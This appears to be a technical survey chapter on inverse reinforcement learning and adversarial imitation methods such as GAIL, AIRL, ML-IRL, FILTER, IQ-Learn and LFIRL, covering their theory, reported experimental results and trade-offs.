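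GAIL's name comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy is the generator. The algorithm collects trips with the current policy, takes one gradient step to improve the discriminator, and then takes one TRPO step to raise the policy's return under the new reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks against behaviour cloning and the two linear methods of Ho, Gupta and Ermon. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged robot, the linear methods did worse than random actions. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in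 which an arm reaches for a target.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. Ho and Ermon reported that it used about as many interactions as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. The total is therefore close to what it takes to solve the inner problem once, whereas Abbeel and Ng's loop solves it in every round. To reduce the number of interactions, Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy. When Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues tried this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), the policy usually got worse at first, because the untrained discriminator gave it meaningless rewards, and the overall gain was very small.

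### Why the finished discriminator is not a reward

If GAIL succeeds completely, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and every action earns the same reward of 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a discriminator is useless as a reward, since any policy is optimal for it. GAIL therefore returns a policy but no reward function that a planner could use in another city.

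A small change to the discriminator can preserve the reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, assumed that the program can calculate the probability $q(\tau)$ with which its policy produces a trajectory. The network then has to supply only the expert's side of the comparison:

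$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}+q(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the commuter takes the ring road on three trips out of four and the learner takes it on two out of four. The best discriminator outputs 0.6 for the ring road, and its output falls to 0.5 once the learner matches her. But in this version the network's own part, $e^{-c}/Z$, should equal 0.75 in both cases, because it describes her behaviour rather than the difference between hers and the learner's. It therefore stays informative after the learner matches her.

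An energy-based model gives every input an energy and makes its probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. Maximum-entropy IRL is such a model, in which a trajectory's energy is its cost. Finn and colleagues prove that training the discriminator above gives the same updates as guided cost learning. The best value of $Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, the gradient for the cost is the likelihood gradient, and the policy minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. They suggest that training may also be more stable, because the network's target no longer depends on the policy, but they did not test this.

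They also explain why adversarial training might be worthwhile even though one could fit the policy to the data directly. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that can represent only one bell curve of steering angles, fitted by maximum likelihood, will centre it between the two and steer into the obstacle. A flexible cost function can assign a low cost to both sides and a high cost to the middle, and a policy trained on it will steer to one side.

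### AIRL and reusable rewards

Fu and colleagues built this discriminator and found that it worked badly on whole trajectories. It overfitted easily and its estimates were very noisy. On a four-legged robot called Ant it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one step at a time:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

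The policy trains on the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so over a whole trip it maximises the total of $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

Without further restrictions, the best $f$ is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. This is a valid reward for her behaviour in the training environment, but it pays the commuter for turning right at a certain junction, not for getting home quickly. If roadworks close the right turn, the reward gives no help. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward and a potential-shaping term,

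$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

and lets $g$ depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome, the best $g$ is the true reward plus a constant, and the best $h$ is the expert's value function plus a constant.

The proof also needs a condition on the environment. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and a chain of such links must connect all states. A grid on which every move leads to a neighbouring cell fails this condition because, if we colour it like a chessboard, every move changes colour and no cell can lead to both a white and a black one. A learned reward could then include a bonus for white cells, which makes no difference until the robot moves to an environment where some moves keep it on the same colour. Adding an action that stays in place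 links the two colours.

In a maze whose wall moved after training, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led a new policy to the goal. In another test, the researchers shrank and disabled two of Ant's legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl and scored 130, while the policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59. Training on the true reward gave 316, so AIRL's reward was useful but far from perfect.

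The state-only form can also hurt imitation in the original environment. On a simulated cheetah, it scored 892, compared with 1,840 for AIRL with an unrestricted reward and 1,643 for GAIL. Orsini and colleagues later found that the shaping term had little effect on imitation. Including $\log\pi$ in the discriminator significantly hurt imitation, mainly with one algorithm that learns from old data. They note that Fu and colleagues introduced both changes to improve transfer, which the later study did not measure.

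### Limits on the discriminator

Ho and Ermon's theory assumes that the algorithm knows both occupancy measures, but a real discriminator is trained on a finite number of points. In a continuous environment the learner almost never visits exactly the same states as the expert, so a flexible network can separate their samples perfectly. Suppose the expert always drives at 50 km/h. The network can output nearly 1 at that speed and nearly 0 at both 51 and 80. The learner then earns almost nothing at either speed, and the reward does not favour 51 over 80, a failure called saturation.

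The usual remedy is to limit how quickly the output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x'.$$

If the discriminator's output is 0.9 at 50 km/h and can change by at most 0.01 per km/h, it must be at least 0.89 at 51 km/h but can fall to 0.6 at 80 km/h. If it falls that far, the rewards at 50 and 80 km/h are 2.2 and 0.9, so the learner has a reason to slow down.

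The Lipschitz condition adds constraints on the reward, with one inequality for each pair of inputs. It also fits Ho and Ermon's framework, because the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 form a convex set, as the average of any two of them also has a constant of at most 1. The largest return gap over this set is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one occupancy measure into the other. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses one network as the discriminator, the reward and the function that measures this distance, and applies the Lipschitz limit in a learned feature space instead of to the raw states.

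Researchers have enforced the limit in three main ways:

- Weight clipping keeps every weight within fixed bounds. This gives only a loose limit and can make the network hard to train.
- A gradient penalty adds $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(\|\nabla D\|-k)^2]$ to the discriminator's loss, often at random points between the expert's data and the learner's. It is a soft constraint that applies only near the points the program samples.
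- Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix so that it cannot stretch any vector. If the activation functions do not stretch distances either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however many layers it has.

All three methods work with ordinary gradient training on small batches. GAIL therefore avoids the constrained solver criticised in the CS 285 lectures, but in practice it often still relies on constraints.

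### How necessary the limits are

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied an off-policy version of GAIL, which reuses stored experience from earlier policies. This reuse can reduce the practice GAIL needs by up to a factor of 100. They used at most ten demonstrations for each of six simulated robot tasks.

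Without a gradient penalty, the learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and randomly softening the labels of the expert's data helped much more, but the learner still earned far less than the expert. With a gradient penalty, the learner came close to the expert's performance, and the other measures added little. The penalty helped substantially on every task except the easiest. A one-sided penalty, which applies only where the slope exceeds $k$, gave similar results, so an upper limit on the slope seems to be enough.

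When the learner used only fresh experience, it reached peak performance without the penalty, and on two tasks it did so sooner. Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how off-policy methods estimate returns. These methods train a value network partly on its own earlier predictions, so a narrow peak in the reward around an expert's data point can become a peak in the value estimates, and the policy then overfits to it. The reward also keeps changing while the value network is learning it. Rescaling the returns did not help and made performance significantly worse on two tasks.

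Orsini and colleagues reached a weaker conclusion from a much larger experiment. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and varied more than 50 design choices together. For each choice, they reported the score a user could expect after trying about 13 random settings of everything else. Spectral normalisation was the best limit overall. Gradient penalties were only slightly worse, as were two standard methods from supervised learning, dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and weight decay (which shrinks the weights).

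They got excellent results with no explicit limit on the four easiest tasks, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used. Limits mattered on the humanoid and on tasks with a simulated hand. Without a limit inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. They suspect that such slow learning itself acts as a limit.

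Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, so the findings are complementary. This is reasonable for those two methods, but it does not explain the good results with no explicit limit. Their claim that a gradient penalty is necessary holds for their settings and computing budget. The two studies together suggest that an off-policy learner needs some way of restraining the discriminator, and that a low learning rate can be enough on easy tasks.

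### Sensitivity to details

In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, though it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ did best with human demonstrations, which covered only two tasks, while AIRL's reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents. Limiting the discriminator also helped more with human demonstrations. People pause to think and do the same task at different speeds, so a discriminator can learn these habits instead of the task.

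A reward can even produce good scores for the wrong reason. GAIL's reward is always positive, so a walking robot earns more by staying upright for longer. The reward $\log D$ is always negative, so the robot can improve its total by falling over immediately to end the episode. On tasks where episodes can end early, GAIL's reward did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added an explicit final state whose reward the discriminator also learns. This suggests that much of the advantage came from the bias towards longer episodes and not from imitation.

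The discriminator's accuracy is also hard to interpret. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which a peg hits a ball, GAIL trained smoothly for about five million steps. The discriminator was right 55 to 60% of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that always outputs 0.5. The policy played badly, even though successful imitation should produce values like these. Tests showed that the discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball, but the policy had failed to use this signal. A discriminator near chance may mean that the learner matches the expert or that the discriminator has learned too little, so users have to check the behaviour itself.

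The opposite problem often occurs early in training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) warns that an overconfident discriminator can give scores near 1 to poor behaviour, which causes sudden jumps in the reward and unstable updates.

### Recent attempts to stabilise training

Most earlier work tried to improve the discriminator. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the discriminator's output becomes a reward. A trained discriminator estimates the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's, which is the ratio shown in the table. Existing methods turn the same ratio into very different rewards. FAIRL, also in the table, is another adversarial method.

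| Reward function | Ratio 1/4 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| AIRL | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| $\log D$ | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |
| FAIRL | 0.35 | 0 | −5.55 |

GAIL's reward is nearly flat where the learner visits a pair too often, so it gives little guidance about what to stop doing. FAIRL's reward becomes extreme where the learner visits a pair too rarely, reaching about −460 when the expert visits it 100 times as often as the learner. This may explain why FAIRL did much worse than the others in Orsini and colleagues' tests.

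Chirra and colleagues searched for a better function by having a language model combine existing functions, written as code, into new candidates. They trained a policy with each candidate on a simple version of Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's. They then tested the best function on simulated robots and two other simple games, with ten demonstrations per task and 16 runs of each method. It performed better overall than all four functions in the table. It also worked with a reinforcement learning algorithm that was not used in the search.

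The new function need not correspond to any distance between occupancy measures, so Ho and Ermon's theory does not apply to it. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up convergence guarantees. They also kept a gradient penalty on the discriminator, so their work does not show that a better reward function makes the limits unnecessary. They considered methods without an adversary, such as IQ-Learn, but report that these methods have had mixed results.

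Adversarial imitation has also spread to language and image models, where researchers use several stabilising measures at once. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the discriminator on stored examples from earlier rounds, updates it several times for each policy update, and clips extreme rewards. *FAIL* (2026), which trains image generators, mixes the expert's examples into the policy's training batches. It also trains the discriminator alone at first and builds it from a network already trained on images.

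Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments support some of these measures more than others. Large stores of old examples worked best for training the discriminator, and doubling its updates helped slightly on the harder tasks. Clipping did little for most reward functions. Mixing in the expert's data helped very little. On the humanoid, even one expert example for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance, possibly because the discriminator had overfitted to the demonstrations and rewarded them too highly.

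## Reducing the cost of repeated policy optimisation

A nested method fully solves the inner problem before every reward update, so its total training time is the number of reward updates multiplied by the time each inner problem takes. Suppose a robot needs 200 reward updates and a million practice steps to learn a good policy for each new reward. At 20 steps a second, the 200 million steps would take 116 days of continuous practice. If each inner problem starts from the previous policy and needs only 50,000 steps, the total falls to just under six days. If the robot updates the reward after every 1,000 steps, it can make 2,000 updates in 28 hours, but each update then relies on a policy that is not yet optimal for the current reward.

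Besides updating the reward and policy together, researchers have made the inner problem easier, replaced the reward with a value function, and removed the alternation between reward and policy updates. On road networks, they can also shorten the inner problem by planning in detail only a short way ahead.

### One policy step for each reward step

Guided cost learning and GAIL already alternated small steps. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, added what they believe is the first proof of how fast such a scheme converges when the reward is nonlinear. (This is a different Zeng from the one behind the driving planner.) They write maximum-entropy IRL as a bilevel problem, in which the constraint is itself an optimisation problem:

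$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\,\big[J_\theta(\pi)+H(\pi)\big].$$

The upper level looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable, and the lower level requires the policy to be optimal for that reward, with the usual entropy bonus. The gradient of the upper level is the likelihood gradient, which compares the expert's trips with trips from $\pi_\theta$. A nested method would compute $\pi_\theta$ afresh for every gradient. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, takes one step on each level:

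1. Estimate the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy's action probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$.
3. Pick one of the expert's trips and record one by the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ along each trip, and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the expert's sum minus the learner's.

The trip in step 3 should come from $\pi_\theta$, but it comes from a policy that has had only one step to adapt to the latest reward. This lag biases the gradient. If the learner drives through town too often, the update lowers the reward for doing so. A lagging policy keeps driving through town, so the next update lowers that reward again. By the time the policy responds, the reward is too low.

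The proof limits the lag with a simple inequality. Let $e_k$ be the largest error in the soft Q-values at step $k$, compared with those of the optimal policy for the current reward. Then

$$e_k\ \le\ \gamma\,e_{k-1}+2L_q\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,$$

where $L_q$ measures how strongly the optimal Q-values react to the weights. Each policy step shrinks the old error by the factor $\gamma$, and each reward step adds some new error. If the reward steps add at most 0.01 each, the error settles at 0.1 or less for $\gamma=0.9$, but it can reach 1 for $\gamma=0.99$. An action's log-probability can be wrong by twice the error in the Q-values, so its probability could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. Tasks with long horizons therefore need smaller reward steps.

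With reward steps proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ iterations, both the average policy error and the average squared gradient shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt K$, so halving them takes four times as many iterations. The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can also happen at a poor solution, such as a reward that wrongly favours descents for the cyclist. For linear rewards the problem is concave, so any point with zero gradient is a global optimum, and a 2025 theorem gives a stronger guarantee for very wide networks. The proof also assumes that the reward's gradient changes smoothly with the weights. ReLU networks violate this assumption because their gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off.

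In practice, ML-IRL replaces steps 1 and 2 with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network with an entropy bonus. Zeng and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots with one demonstration each. They tried one version with a state-only reward and one with an unrestricted reward, and the better of the two scored highest on every robot. It beat f-IRL, an earlier method that also updates reward and policy together, by 1 to 9%. Zeng and colleagues also repeated Fu, Luo and Levine's test with the ant that loses the use of two legs. A new policy trained on ML-IRL's state-only reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL's reward, 130 for AIRL's and 320 for the true reward.

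ML-IRL still has to train one policy from start to finish, in an environment the learner can interact with. If optimising that policy is hard, taking small steps doesn't make it easier.

### Starting from the expert's states

Exploration can make even one inner problem impractical to solve. If a trip has 20 junctions with three exits at each, and the reward is zero except at the end of one particular route, a learner that starts from home has about 3.5 billion sequences of turns to try. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the number of interactions traditional IRL needs can grow as the number of actions raised to the power of the trip's length.

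But the demonstrations show which states an expert driver passes through. The learner can therefore start at the last junction the expert reached, where it has only three exits to try. Once it has found the best one, it starts at the junction before, where it again has three exits to try and has already learned how to continue. Working backwards in this way takes 60 attempts.

Swamy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called MMDP, which learns a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. At each time step, the learner starts in states from the demonstrations, takes a random action, and then follows the policies already learned for later steps until the trip ends. MMDP chooses the policy for that time step by playing the game between reward and policy on these partial trips. For a trip of $T$ steps, the number of interactions needed per time step grows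 with $T^3$. A second algorithm, NRMM, learns one policy for all time steps by starting the learner in the expert's states at random times.

Copying the expert's actions would take even less computation, but the learner gets information from finishing each trip that it would not get from copying. In one of the paper's examples, a grid has three rows, the expert always stays in the middle row, and the goal is to stay out of the bottom row. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row. A learner that copies the expert would stay in the middle row on the first step and then sometimes end up in the bottom row for the rest of the trip. With MMDP, the learner finds from its partial trips that if it moves up first, the slip only takes it back to the middle row.

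The disadvantage is that the learner practises from states it may never reach by itself. One early mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited. With an average training error of $\epsilon$, its return over $T$ steps can fall short of the expert's by as much as $\epsilon T^2$, and this bound cannot be improved. Traditional IRL has a bound of $\epsilon T$, with $\epsilon$ measured from the usual starting states. With 1,000 steps and an error of 0.001 in both cases, the bound is 1,000 for this method and 1 for traditional IRL.

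FILTER, a combined method, starts each practice run from an expert state with a fixed probability, often one half, and otherwise from the normal start. Its shortfall is at most the smaller of the two bounds, but nobody has proved that training on the mixture makes either error small.

Swamy and colleagues compared FILTER with an improved version of GAIL on simulated walking robots and on mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, giving each learner 25 demonstrations. On the walking tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. FILTER found good policies much faster on four of the five tasks. It worked best on the walking tasks when half of the runs started from expert states, and in the mazes, where exploration is harder, when all of them did.

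FILTER needs an environment that can start from any state. Many simulators can do this, but nobody can place a real robot mid-stride at full speed. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) tests a substitute, in which a policy that copies the expert brings the robot to an expert-like state before the learner takes over. This gave no visible benefit on a simulated humanoid, where the copying policy was poor.

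### Expert data in policy training

In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) get a similar benefit without resets. They observe that the inner problem is harder than it needs to be. Suppose the learner drives through town, with nine stops, and the commuter takes the ring road, with two. A reward of −1 per stop exposes the difference, but a country road with no stops would be optimal under that reward even if the drive took an hour. A learner that looks for the optimum has to find the country road, and the next reward then has to steer it away again, whereas a learner that only has to do as well as the commuter can settle for the ring road.

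Ren and colleagues prove that this is enough. Over $N$ rounds with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, a random choice among the policies satisfies

$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[J_{r_i}(\pi_E)-J_{r_i}(\pi_i)\big]+\delta_N$$

under the true reward $r$. The sum is the learner's average shortfall against the expert, and the optimal policy for each reward does not appear in it. The last term, $\delta_N$, measures how much more of a difference the best single reward would have exposed than the rewards actually chosen. It tends to zero if the rewards come from a suitable online learning algorithm, such as gradient descent. The proof assumes that the possible rewards form a convex set, so it covers neural rewards only in an idealised form.

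The HyPE algorithm trains the value network on equal numbers of expert and learner trajectories, all scored with the current reward. The value network therefore learns early that the expert's states are worth reaching, without the learner having to find them by chance first. HyPE's efficiency guarantee needs strong assumptions, including that the value network can represent the result of every update.

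A second algorithm, HyPER, also learns a model that predicts the next state. It trains the policy inside this model, where it can start from any expert state, and uses the real environment only to collect more data. Errors in the model add to the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's in proportion to the square of the episode length.

On simulated walking robots with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level faster than GAIL-like training, FILTER and IQ-Learn, and their lead grew on harder tasks. HyPER used 150,000 environment steps, while the other interactive methods used a million. In the large maze, FILTER earned no reward without expert data in policy training. Ren and colleagues, who include several of FILTER's inventors, explain that its best published maze results had also used such data, although the earlier paper did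 not mention it. HyPE made some progress in the maze but did worse than copying the expert unless it also had resets. Without resets in the real environment, HyPER did better than copying the expert, and it matched copying with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

Simpler versions of the same idea also help. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes adding the expert's trajectories to the learner's stored experience and labelling them with high rewards. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also adds them, and uses the expert's next action when it estimates the value of an expert state, because an untrained policy might choose a bad action there and make the state look worthless. Both changes work with any IRL method whose policy learns from stored experience, and together they significantly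 sped up training on simulated robots.

### IQ-Learn

Maximum-entropy planning turns a reward into soft Q-values. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, run the calculation backwards. They rearrange the equation that defines those values, called the soft Bellman equation, into

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Any table of Q-values defines a reward. The optimal policy for that reward is $\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, so there is no need to search for it by solving an inner policy optimisation problem.

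In Ho and Ermon's objective for IRL, the best return plus entropy that any policy can achieve now equals the average of $V$ over the starting states. With their penalty $\psi$ on the reward, the whole problem becomes

$$\max_Q\ \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r_Q(s,a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)]\;-\;\psi(r_Q).$$

One function, $Q$, takes the place of both the reward and the policy. The usual penalty is $c$ times the expert's average squared reward.

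Without the penalty, this objective is concave in $Q$ because $V$, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is convex and appears only with a minus sign, while everything else is linear in $Q$. The same argument covers the squared penalty as long as the rewards stay below $1/(2c)$, where $r-cr^2$ stops increasing. A table of Q-values therefore has no bad local optima, but a neural network still does, as with a neural reward, because its outputs are not linear in its weights.

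The first two terms also simplify in a revealing way. As in potential shaping, the discounted sum of $V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ along any trip is just $V(s_0)$. Together the two terms therefore equal

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\log\pi_Q(a\mid s),$$

which is the objective of behaviour cloning. With unlimited data, the transition probabilities influence the solution only through the penalty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) spells out what this means for the reward. Adding any number $b(s)$ to all the Q-values in a state leaves the first two terms unchanged but adds potential shaping to the reward. The penalty alone decides between these rewards, and it favours small ones, not true ones.

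With continuous actions, computing $V$ requires an integral that IQ-Learn cannot evaluate exactly. It therefore trains a separate policy network to approximate $\pi_Q$ and alternates between updating this network and the $Q$ network. This brings back some of the alternation that learning $Q$ alone avoids, although the policy has a known target for each $Q$.

Garg and colleagues implemented IQ-Learn by adding fewer than 15 lines of code to a standard reinforcement learning program. With one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On the Atari game Space Invaders, it learned from images and reached the expert's level after about 300,000 steps, using 20 demonstrations. It can also learn from recordings alone, without interacting with the environment.

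### Criticism of IQ-Learn

Later researchers have found IQ-Learn less stable than these results suggest. In Ren and colleagues' tests with random actions, it did worse than behaviour cloning on some tasks and trained erratically on others. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce its published scores on the ant and the humanoid, so they used the scores from the original paper. This makes the ant comparison with ML-IRL unfair, because the two methods learned from different experts. IQ-Learn reached 93% of a weaker expert's score, while ML-IRL reached 84% of a stronger expert's score.

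Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, trace part of the instability to the penalty. If it covers only the expert's data, nothing limits the reward where the expert rarely goes. Where the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the expert does, the best reward for $c=1$ is −49.5, and the limit is minus infinity. Garg and colleagues had already changed the penalty in their program so that it covered the learner's data too. With equal weight on both, the best reward is

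$$r^*(s,a)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In the same example it is −0.98. But the penalty now depends on the policy, so $\pi_Q$ is no longer the exact solution of the inner problem. The formula also gives zero everywhere once the learner matches the expert. Only the entropy bonus, which keeps the two slightly apart, prevents the reward from becoming as uninformative as GAIL's finished discriminator.

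Al-Hafez and colleagues found that IQ-Learn also mishandles the end of an episode. It gives final states a value of zero, which may be too high. In a small test, a point had to reach a green area without touching a red one that ended the episode. IQ-Learn often failed, but succeeded once they corrected the value of final states.

Al-Hafez and colleagues' method, LS-IQ, keeps Q-values within fixed limits. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, all values stay between −100 and 100, and the network learns to give every expert action the value 100. They admit that they can justify this fixed target only by intuition, but it improved the results significantly. Adding a network that restores the exact policy update made little difference. They report that LS-IQ scores as well as or better than IQ-Learn and GAIL. The drone planner in *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ because IQ-Learn is unstable with continuous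 actions.

A more basic problem is that a reward recovered from Q-values can change when the environment changes. Suppose a right turn has a Q-value of 3 and leads to a road with a value of 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for the turn is $3-0.9\times2=1.2$. If roadworks later make the turn lead to a dead end with a value of 0, the formula gives a reward of 3, although the driver's preferences have not changed. This happens because the Q-value is still based on the old road network. Swamy and colleagues add that demonstrations from environments with different dynamics, such as cars with different tyres, may not give consistent Q-values.

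Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's reward cannot simply be reused, because it depends on the environment's dynamics. They reported a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards for a one-legged hopping robot in its original environment. But on the ant with disabled legs, a policy trained on IQ-Learn's reward scored −1, compared with 188 for ML-IRL. Ren and colleagues point out that this dependence is harmless where the dynamics never change, as in text generation.

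### Recovering the reward without a loop

A reward method can avoid alternating between reward updates and policy optimisation if it treats the expert's policy as known. For a maximum-entropy expert, $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and an ordinary classifier can estimate the left-hand side from demonstrations. Only $V$, one number for each state, remains unknown.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) obtains it from an extra assumption about the reward. The simplest version is an anchor action, whose reward is known in every state. If waiting, $a_0$, always has a reward of zero, then $Q(s,a_0)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and so

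$$V(s)=-\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big].$$

This is the equation for the value of always waiting, with $-\log\pi_E(a_0\mid s)$ as the reward. Regression can solve it without optimising any policy, and $Q$ and $r$ follow by substitution. The paper proves error bounds for finite data, but the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on the assumption about waiting.

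*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion policy for continuous actions. A diffusion policy learns to remove random noise from the expert's actions, and in doing so learns the score, $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the direction in which a small change makes an action more typical of the expert. Since $V(s)$ does not depend on the action, the score is also the slope of $Q$. If a driver's steering angles in some state follow a bell curve around 10° with a standard deviation of 2°, the score at 12° is −0.5 per degree, so $Q$ falls at a rate of 0.5 per degree at that angle.

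The method, LFIRL, then trains four networks in sequence:

1. It trains a Q-network whose slopes match the score. A hinge penalty also requires each expert action to beat slightly altered versions of itself by a margin.
2. It fits $V$ to the finished Q-network with a regression loss that is convex in each state's value.
3. It learns an offset $b(s)$ to add to both, because slopes leave one unknown number per state. It chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give final states a value of zero, and then fits $V$ again.
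4. It trains a reward network to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

Each network stays fixed once its stage is over, so updating the reward never requires a new policy. The offsets add potential shaping to the reward and, as in IQ-Learn, a preference for small rewards helps to choose them. They would not change the best policy if the values were exact and final states were treated correctly, but removing them made the results worse on every group of tasks, probably because the learned values are not exact.

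The method uses only recorded data, but it needs trips by a reference policy as well as the expert's. Someone has to choose this policy, because the theory compares the expert with it. The theory also assumes that the expert is a maximum-entropy planner and that the diffusion policy has learned the score exactly. Because the method relies on gradients, it does not apply directly to discrete choices such as left or right.

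Chen and colleagues compared LFIRL with eight methods on three mazes and three robot manipulation tasks. The table shows running times for two of the tasks and the correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over all six. DRAIL is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator.

| Method | Small maze (hours) | Kitchen robot (hours) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
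| LFIRL, including the diffusion policy | 0.43 | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| DRAIL | 1.70 | 3.33 | 0.63 |
| AIRL | 1.38 | 9.55 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 13.72 | 0.53 |
| ML-IRL | 9.76 | 18.42 | 0.69 |
| ML-IRL from recordings | 3.09 | 6.83 | 0.47 |

LFIRL was between 1.7 and 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative on each task. Every method had the same budget of steps, so the times do not show how long each one takes to reach a given quality. LFIRL also produces only a reward, so a user still has to solve the inner problem once to get a policy that maximises it. IQ-Learn's average correlation of 0.53 is far below the 0.99 that Garg and colleagues reported for one robot.

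High correlations did not guarantee good behaviour. Policies trained on LFIRL's rewards reached the goal 98% of the time in the small maze, but 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one. Halving or doubling the margin used in the first stage reduced success in the small maze from 98% to about 60%. Changing the reference policy from uniform to bell-shaped lowered the score on one simulated robot from 285 to 208 and raised it on another from 3,414 to 3,868. LFIRL also needs demonstrations that cover the expert's actions densely, and the maze experiments used 2,000 demonstrations.

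### What each method gives up

A robotics team with a simulator can combine resets with expert data. Ren and colleagues recommend HyPER for real robots whose dynamics are easy to model, especially if one robot has to learn several tasks in the same kitchen and can reuse the model. FILTER, HyPE and HyPER all return a policy. They also train a reward, but they choose it to expose the learner's current mistakes, so the final reward need not describe the expert's preferences.

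| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL | Practice in the environment | Reward and policy | 188 |
| FILTER | Practice from any chosen state | Policy | Not tested |
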